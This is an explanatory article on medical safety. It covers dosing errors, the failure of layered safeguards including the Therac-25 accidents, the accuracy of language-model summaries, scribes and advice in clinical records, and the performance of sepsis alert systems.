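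| Whole dose entered as a dose per kilogram | The patient's weight in kilograms | 3 for a small newborn, 38½ for the boy in San Francisco, 70 for many adults |

A doubled dose may be harder to notice than a larger error, because ordinary doses of many drugs vary by a factor of two. A single letter can also cause confusion between a daily total and a single dose. *Medication Overdose* (Kaushal, 2003) describes a 15-year-old boy whose doctor ordered the antiseizure drug phenytoin in "mg/kg/d" without specifying whether "d" meant day or dose. The boy got about three times the right amount before a pharmacist called that same day.

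A decimal error can persist even when later calculations are correct. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a woman who took the heart drug digoxin. Her medication list at home gave the dose as 0.0625, with no unit. By the time she moved to a rehabilitation facility, this had become 0.625 mg. The facility's software didn't accept milligrams, so a doctor correctly converted the figure to 625 micrograms. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and didn't call the doctor, although hospital policy required the call. A nurse copied the order and gave the drug, and the patient died.

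A dose that is ten times too small can also cause serious harm. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a patient who got 150 mg of an antiseizure drug instead of 1,500 mg and had a seizure that left permanent neurological damage. In another of its cases, a transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8, and the patient died.

Someone preparing a tenfold overdose of tablets might notice the number, though in San Francisco a dose of 38½ tablets still reached the patient. An overdose may be harder to notice in an injection. Standard insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so 10 units take up 0.1 millilitres and 100 units take up 1 millilitre, and both fit in the same small syringe.

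Newer software hasn't eliminated these slips. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians published in January 2026, one respondent reported a mix-up between milligrams and millilitres of an opioid. Another reported that the ordering software let doctors prescribe dangerously high doses for newborns. A survey like this gives little idea of how often such errors happen.

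### Layers that fail together

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up and let an error through. Some holes are momentary, such as a pharmacist's distraction. Others, which Reason called latent, come from decisions a designer or manager made long before, such as the choice of a default unit.

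The model is reassuring if the layers fail independently of one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

If the later reviewers trust the earlier ones, the second might miss 70% of the errors that got past the first, and the third might miss 70% of those that got past both. The chance that an error gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1 in 20, which is 49 times as high as if each reviewer independently missed 10%. Each reviewer could still catch 90% of errors overall, so a hospital that tested them one at a time wouldn't see the problem.

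In Reason's picture, one latent condition can put holes in several slices, but people who feel safe because there are five layers usually assume that the layers fail separately, or almost so. In San Francisco the robot and the scanner both took the order as given, so their agreement with it was no evidence that the dose was right. The software's dose limit and the nurse's sense of a normal dose did draw on outside information, and both pointed to an error. The staff had three correct warnings, two from the software's alerts and one from the nurse's own sense of the dose, but went with the safeguards that agreed with the order.

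Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a similar case with insulin. A doctor who rarely prescribed it saw "U-100", the label for the standard concentration, and took it for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy's software had no upper limit for insulin. The nurse was surprised, but she scanned the patient's wristband and the drug, saw that both matched the electronic record, and gave the injection. She still felt uneasy, so she checked the patient's earlier records and found that he had been on 10 units. She measured his blood sugar and gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm. The earlier records were an independent check on the order, and consulting them before the injection could have prevented the overdose.

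I doubt there is a good answer to whether the person or the computer was at fault in such cases. Horsky, Kuperman and Patel reconstructed an overdose of potassium chloride from the ordering system's logs, interviews with the clinicians and an inspection of the screens. They concluded that it arose from the way people and software interacted.

Sometimes a hospital can prevent the initial error. PSNet reports a case in which an ordering system's default of three times a day led to a phenytoin overdose. The resident overrode the alert, and the community pharmacy didn't question the order. The hospital then changed the default to once a day, so people later in the process don't have to catch that error.

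### Which errors staff caught in 1993

The classic figures on how often staff catch medication errors come from *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995). For six months in 1993, nurse investigators visited 11 units of two Boston hospitals at least daily, asked staff about errors and read every patient's record. They counted only errors that injured someone or could have, and found 334.

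| Stage | Errors | Errors that staff intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Of the errors that were intercepted, nurses caught 86% and pharmacists 12%. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that began with the order, a better rate than for most other ordering errors, but only 2 of the 34 that began at the bedside.

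The 2% figure may be slightly low because of how the researchers counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the researchers could count an error at ordering, another at dispensing and a third at administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. Some "administration errors" were therefore failures to catch earlier ones. But this can't explain much of the gap. Only 55 of the harmful or potentially harmful events involved errors at more than one stage, and removing 55 administration errors would raise the rate to only about 3%.

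The more important reason is that nobody checks the dose after the nurse. In a case that PSNet describes, a doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin for a woman in the emergency department. The nurse read it as 8,000 mg, which took 32 vials instead of 4. The patient died several minutes after the infusion.

The true catch rates in 1993 were probably lower at every stage, because the investigators would have missed any error that nobody noticed and that left no trace in the record. The figures are also dated, since doctors wrote most of those orders by hand and entered only about 12% of the erroneous ones by computer. Many hospitals now scan barcodes at the last stage, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to the catch rate there today.

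In an interview with PSNet, Wachter cites a newer figure of a different kind, from a study in which researchers attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks this is an underestimate, because people may not blame the technology when a doctor ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day. But he says he wouldn't go to a hospital without computerised ordering and barcodes, since illegible handwriting used to kill people too.

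### The Therac-25

In radiotherapy the machine gives the dose itself, within seconds, while the operator sits in another room. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people, some of whom died. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). It has gaps because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation and information about the software is incomplete.

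The machine had two modes. For electron treatment it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the area to be treated. For X-ray treatment it used a beam about a hundred times as strong and put a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The strong beam was never supposed to reach a patient unless the target was in place.

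In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the mistake and carried on. But the software had already begun setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed any correction finished within that time. The turntable went to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength, and the screen showed the treatment she wanted. A slower typist would not have triggered this error, which programmers call a race condition because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

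The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't usefully explain. It also wrongly indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, because the burst had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Pressing the key was normal because the machine often stopped for minor reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such stops on some days.

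*Computer-Related Healthcare Risks* (Neumann, 2024) explains that the Therac-20, which came before the Therac-25, had a physical interlock that stopped the beam from doing damage in the wrong configuration. The Therac-20's software had the same fault as the Therac-25's, but on the older machine it blew fuses and hurt nobody. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left such interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Yet according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis didn't include the software. The same program set up the beam and checked that the setup was safe, so a shared-cause failure was possible, in which one fault made both the setup and the check fail.

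AECL was slow to believe the reports. When the physicist at the first hospital asked whether the machine could have burned a patient in this way, the company told him it couldn't. After an accident in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Early in 1986, it told a third hospital that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused a patient's injury. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the Tyler accident either, and they suggested that an electric shock might have caused it.

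The Tyler hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into use. In April the same operator made the same quick correction and got the same message, Malfunction 54, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator, who used the machine every day, until they could produce the malfunction at will and show the manufacturer what was wrong.

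AECL first told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. In January 1987, a different software fault caused a patient's overdose in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner consider coding errors like these unusual. They attribute most computer-related accidents to software that does what its designers specified in a situation they hadn't thought through. The ordering software in San Francisco fits that description. The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Because the circuit was separate from the software, it could also protect patients from software faults that nobody had found yet.

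## What errors do language models add to medical records and advice?

In January 2024 Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan published an article in JAMA about language models that summarise medical records. They described a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a dry cough, to which the model's summary added the word "fever". EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports their concern that the addition could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia when the original report would not have. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Need Finetuning* (2024) says the word "completes an illness script", which is the set of symptoms that doctors associate with a disease.

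Language models produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Fever often appears beside chills and a cough in medical writing, which probably explains why the model added it. For the same reason, a reader is unlikely to question it.

Goodman also found that running the same prompt on the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions for the patient. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may therefore get a summary that favours that diagnosis and mistake this for independent support.

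### Which errors can a reader see?

Absurd errors are the easiest to notice. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic in Amsterdam. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Readers who notice such errors may still need the prescription list to find out what the note should say.

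Language models can expand abbreviations wrongly, and some of these errors are easy to spot. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of advice software in African primary care, gives the example of "FGC", which the clinician used to mean "fair general condition" and the model expanded to "female genital circumcision". Other errors are harder to catch. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either would look normal in a medical history.

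Wrong details in a medical record usually look normal. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe on simulated conversations about patients' medicines, using video as well as sound. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. It recorded one 145 mg medicine as 160 mg, and an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. Someone reading only the note could not detect either error.

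An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is a claim that has no basis in the patient's record or in what anyone said. Whether a reader notices one depends on what else they know. Meijer and de Jong found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note for a patient who had mentioned having had cancer. The cardiologist would know they gave no such advice, but a family doctor who received the note later would have less reason to doubt it.

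Omissions are hard to notice from the note alone. A note that leaves out a patient's weight loss reads exactly like one about someone whose weight is steady. A reviewer can find the gap only by opening the source or by already knowing the patient. A doctor who reviews a scribe's draft soon after the visit can check it against their own memory of the conversation, but a doctor who summarises a ten-day hospital stay wasn't present for most of it and has to rely on the record.

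### How one wrong word spreads

Suppose a scribe adds "fever" to an admission note and the doctor signs it. The next day a colleague copies the history into a new note, and a specialist repeats it the day after. By the time a language model summarises the stay, three notes mention a fever. Nobody has measured a high temperature, and the later notes only repeat the first, but the three look like separate observations. Correcting the first note later doesn't correct the copies.

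Summarising software may not use the temperature chart, even when the chart would contradict the notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from Epic, which makes hospital record systems. The tool took in clinical notes, lists of the patient's problems and coded events. It received vital signs and laboratory results only if someone had written them into a note.

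Some tools link each statement to the note it came from. Readers can use these links to catch a "fever" that the summarising model added. But if the note already contains the error, the link seems to confirm it, much as the barcode scanner in San Francisco confirmed that the tablets matched a wrong order.

Other software may also act on a scribe's text. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) calls scribes a "gateway technology" because they determine what later systems can read. The scribe in Amsterdam can already suggest orders for the doctor to approve. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at three hospitals in Taiwan that summarises medical notes for the next shift and drafts recommendations for nursing care. Before the hospitals introduced it, nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes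 to complete a patient's handover document, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards they took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes, including the time to review the draft. This helps busy nurses but leaves them little time to compare the draft with the record.

### How often do these errors occur?

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examines 100 randomly chosen adult visits to UCSF's emergency department between 2012 and 2023. Reviewers checked summaries by two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, against the records. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained unsupported statements, 47% left out relevant information and 10% contained inaccuracies. A third of the GPT-4 summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by GPT-3.5-turbo.

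The unsupported statements and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for further care, where a reader might act on them. Omissions clustered in the patient's account of the illness and the findings of the physical examination. Most of the errors were minor, with an average score of 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible, but a busy emergency department treats tens of thousands of people a year, so even errors this rare would occur regularly.

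Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in machine-written notes. They found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of it significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

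A rate of 1.47% per sentence is closer to 42% per summary than it looks. If a summary has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported sentence is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, notes that definitions also differ: some researchers count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

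The highest recent figure for individual statements comes from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated another Epic tool across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the researchers used software to split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and check each one. The software flagged 11.79% of the claims as unsupported, or about seven per summary.

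Yesil Science overstates its evidence when it concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. The researchers had validated the checking software against physicians on only five summaries, containing 295 claims. The software and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of those claims. If every disagreement was a false alarm and the same rate held for the other summaries, about a quarter of the claims flagged as fabricated would be accurate, and the true fabrication rate would be nearer 9%, which is still high. With only five summaries, the validation also can't rule out a larger error in either direction.

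The researchers also found that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so this doesn't mean it lost 94% of the information, but it could easily miss an important fact that appears in only one note. When they generated a summary again, the second version had the same meaning as the first only 37.9% of the time. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians they surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification.

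### Are clinicians' own summaries better?

Clinicians also forget things, copy old mistakes and write in a hurry. Studies of discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, offer the best comparison between clinicians and models. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), 22 physicians judged model-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at UCSF without knowing which was which. They rated overall quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model-written summaries and 3.77 for the physician-written ones.

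The model's summaries were more concise than the physicians' but less complete, and they contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82. A typical error was equally harmful in either version, scoring about 1.35 out of 7. The model's summaries averaged 0.84 for potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians', probably because the model made more errors. Both averages are low, and only one summary, written by the model, could have caused permanent harm.

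Mehri and colleagues reached a similar result with 292 pairs of summaries from the Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians, who also didn't know which version the model had written, rated the two versions as equally correct, and the model's as less complete but more concise. Both reviewers of a pair said they would trust the physician's version in routine care in 95.5% of cases, and the model's in 85.3%. Both rejected the model's version in nine cases. The researchers had switched off editing, so these figures describe the raw drafts.

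Imperial College London reports a comparison of summaries from 1,294 hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half the clinicians' originals. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which were which, would have approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also rated the model's summaries as more accurate and less likely to contain harmful mistakes or gaps.

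The difference is large, but the available account leaves some doubts. The two kinds of summary described different patients, and Imperial College London doesn't explain how it divided them. Its account refers to a paper in the journal JMIR AI. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026), a paper in that journal by the same research group, covers only 52 patients and a different model, GPT-4. On the nine cases the team held back for testing, doctors would have signed eight summaries, five of them after minor changes, and judged seven accurate.

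The clinicians' summaries may also have been weaker in London than in San Francisco or the Netherlands. A model can outperform a rushed junior doctor without being especially reliable. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors in London raised concerns about lost information as Chelsea and Westminster Hospital piloted a similar tool.

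A draft can also influence the person who edits it. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked ten junior doctors to edit machine-written and clinician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) reports that the doctors had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit. They changed 32% of the characters in the machine drafts, compared with 45% in the clinicians' drafts. After editing, the machine drafts were at least as complete as the clinicians' but still contained more unsupported statements. The doctors had little time and had never met the patients, so they had little to check the drafts against except the record.

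The most encouraging results come from a tool that doctors used in real care. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked its own drafts of hospital summaries for unsupported statements. In a ten-week pilot at a Stanford Health Care unit, a team led by François Grolleau emailed the drafts overnight to the doctors in charge, who could use, edit or ignore them. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the doctors used its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

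The doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 drafts. They reported missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in 2. They thought 88 had no potential for harm, one could have caused moderate harm, and none could have caused severe harm. Some of the omitted events happened after the tool had written the draft, so leaving them out wasn't a failure of summarising. Other omissions concerned laboratory results stored outside the notes.

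These doctors knew their patients, so they were better able than outside reviewers to notice gaps. But they could report only the errors they noticed, and a sample of 100 drafts is too small to test for rare errors, as are the first 250 renewals in Utah's agreement with Legion.

### Notes drafted from recorded visits

Meijer and de Jong found that doctors who used AI scribes made more eye contact with patients and spent about 30% less time on documentation for each visit. There is less evidence on accuracy. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, summarises a review in The Lancet Digital Health of 52 studies published since 2023. Only four were randomised trials, and few studies formally checked the notes. Where researchers did check, omissions were a recurring problem. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence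 Scribes* compared six commercial scribes and found omissions in the notes from all six.

One of the more detailed checks comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where an AI scribe drafted 7,545 clinical notes in two months of 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians to assess a sample of the drafts from their own clinics, and the physicians assessed 356.

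| Problem | Share of drafts | An example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | The patient's account of weight loss and fatigue |
| Unsupported statement | 11.5% | A history of osteoporosis without supporting evidence |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | A spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's |
| Bias | 1.1% | None given |

The physicians found no problems in about two thirds of the drafts. They rated most errors mild or moderate, but 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained one that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. In one, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and in another, a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At the same rate, about 400 of all 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error before review.

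The true share could be higher or lower. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, most assessed fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for, and each decided alone how serious an error was. They also relied on their memory of the visit, although they usually assessed the draft the same day.

It is harder to tell how carefully physicians corrected their notes. The scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of them unchanged. This could be reasonable, since many drafts had no errors. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which seems too wide to result from differences in the drafts alone. Some of the variation may reflect personal style.

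Letting software write the notes could also change how a doctor thinks. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that writing a note helps doctors decide what matters and test their ideas about a case. They cite a project in which experts judged that about one in six machine-drafted assessments before anaesthesia would worsen clinical decisions. Even a perfectly accurate scribe might deprive the doctor of a chance to notice something odd. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens, and doctors may also make fewer mistakes if the scribe leaves them less exhausted.

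### Advice that leaves something out

A language model that gives advice can make all the errors described above, and it can also misjudge correct information. In the evaluation from African primary care, reviewers found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). The model sometimes applied the wrong threshold. For example, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where that reading is normal because the altitude is about 1,800 metres. Still, the reviewers thought 83% of the responses fully addressed the clinical problem and another 14% mostly did.

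Researchers have to decide what good advice would contain before they can measure harm from missing advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026), a Stanford-led study, did this for 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A model made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

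Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

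The remaining severe errors could be more visible. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of an immune therapy. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and consulting her cancer specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion. A doctor reading Gemini's plan can see the risky step and question it, but a sensible plan that leaves out an urgent test contains no such step to alert them.

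The omission figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The grading software was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a practising doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the rates as indicators for this set of cases, not as estimates of how often real patients are harmed.

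*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate test of six models, all of which scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by commission. GPT-5.2, for instance, averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it also graded the answers, so the ranking deserves some caution.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of how doctors use such advice. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but they still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Combining their own ideas with every suggestion it made would have produced plans that scored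 higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

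## What happens when a machine raises the alarm and a person must respond?

A doctor chooses when to ask a language model for advice, but an alarm interrupts. The doctor or nurse may be busy with another patient and has to decide whether to stop and respond. Much of the evidence on such alarms comes from sepsis alerts, in which software scans every patient's record for signs of sepsis and warns the staff when it finds them.

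### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Its alert detects 80% of those 20 and also flags 10% of the other patients. That makes 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in seven is right. Most alerts are false because there are 49 times as many patients without sepsis as with it.

If p is the share of patients with the condition, s the share of those patients whom the alert catches, and f the share of the other patients whom it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Changing one number at a time gives these results:

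| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| The alert catches 95% of sepsis cases | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| The alert flags only 5% of the other patients | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

Catching more of the sick patients barely changes the result. Halving the false alarms helps more, but how common the condition is matters most.

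An alert that is right one time in seven can still be useful. A flagged patient in the example is seven times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. If a nurse takes five minutes to check each alert, checking all 114 takes nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for every case of sepsis. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on a disease that kills so many people. But real software often flags the same patient repeatedly, and doctors are already treating many of the patients it flags correctly.

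### Alert fatigue

People respond less to warnings when most of them prove false or unimportant, a problem called alert fatigue. It probably contributed to the overdose in San Francisco, where a doctor and a pharmacist each closed a correct warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how closing false alerts can become a habit, so clinicians close true ones too.

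Researchers usually measure how often clinicians override a warning, or go ahead despite it. Across 34 studies of warnings about drug interactions, the override rate ranged from 55% to 98%. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* covers a broader mix of 157,483 medication alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and the researchers, led by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital, judged that about half of those overrides, or roughly a quarter of all the alerts, were made without a good reason. Clinicians overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list, which may do little harm, but they also overrode 78% of recommendations about patients' kidneys.

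*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may override a warning because it is a duplicate or because they know of an exception. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians are tired or careless. If 90% of a hospital's warnings are useless, its doctors should override that 90%. A lasting fall in how often staff act on correct warnings would be better evidence of alert fatigue.

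Hospitals can also create the problem by warning about too much. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital where 54% of "warning" alerts led staff to stop a prescription, but only 1% of "reminder" alerts did, leaving more than 51,000 reminders that did not stop one. The "warning" label was used for more serious problems, so the label alone may not explain the difference.

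### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

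At a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic had reported much better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47,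 slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment.

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned model that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four US health systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The latest evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), also ran it silently, at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston.

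| Version and place | Hospital visits | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, Michigan | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| New version, four health systems | 227,091 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| New version, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 82% | 11% |
| New version, Tufts | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. The rows are hard to compare because the researchers chose different cut-offs and the Michigan study defined sepsis differently. But Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients in the four health systems, and the new one did better on every measure at every site. Even so, its alerts are right about as often as the alert in the worked example.

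The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. One health system needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

A nurse who sees every alert faces even more false ones, because the model recalculates the score all day. In the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Tufts, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, counting an alert as true if the patient developed sepsis within eight hours.

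Wong and colleagues recommend muting a patient's alerts for a while after the first one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which mutes a later alert that would have been correct. Their test may make muting look worse than it is, because it counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false even though a nurse who responded to it might have noticed something. The model was also the generic version, which Tufts had not trained on local patients.

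An early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor has acted. In the 2026 study of four health systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, which is enough time to matter. But the study counted only patients who eventually got antibiotics and a test for infection, so it couldn't show whether the model would have found patients whom clinicians missed.

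None of these studies measured whether the new model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that either version improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. It compared patients treated before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if nobody was saved.

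### A trial that counted deaths

The SCREEN trial tested whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. Yaseen Arabi of King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh led it at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the alert software, which used a rule called qSOFA. The rule gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert. The rule ignores temperature, so a missed fever could not prevent an alert.

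At first the software ran on all 45 wards without showing its alerts to anyone. The researchers then switched on the display in five randomly chosen wards at a time, until every ward had it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, lets researchers compare wards with and without visible alerts over the same period, and each ward with its own past.

Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. The last column adjusts for differences between wards and over time.

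| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted effect of visible alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower odds |
| Emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
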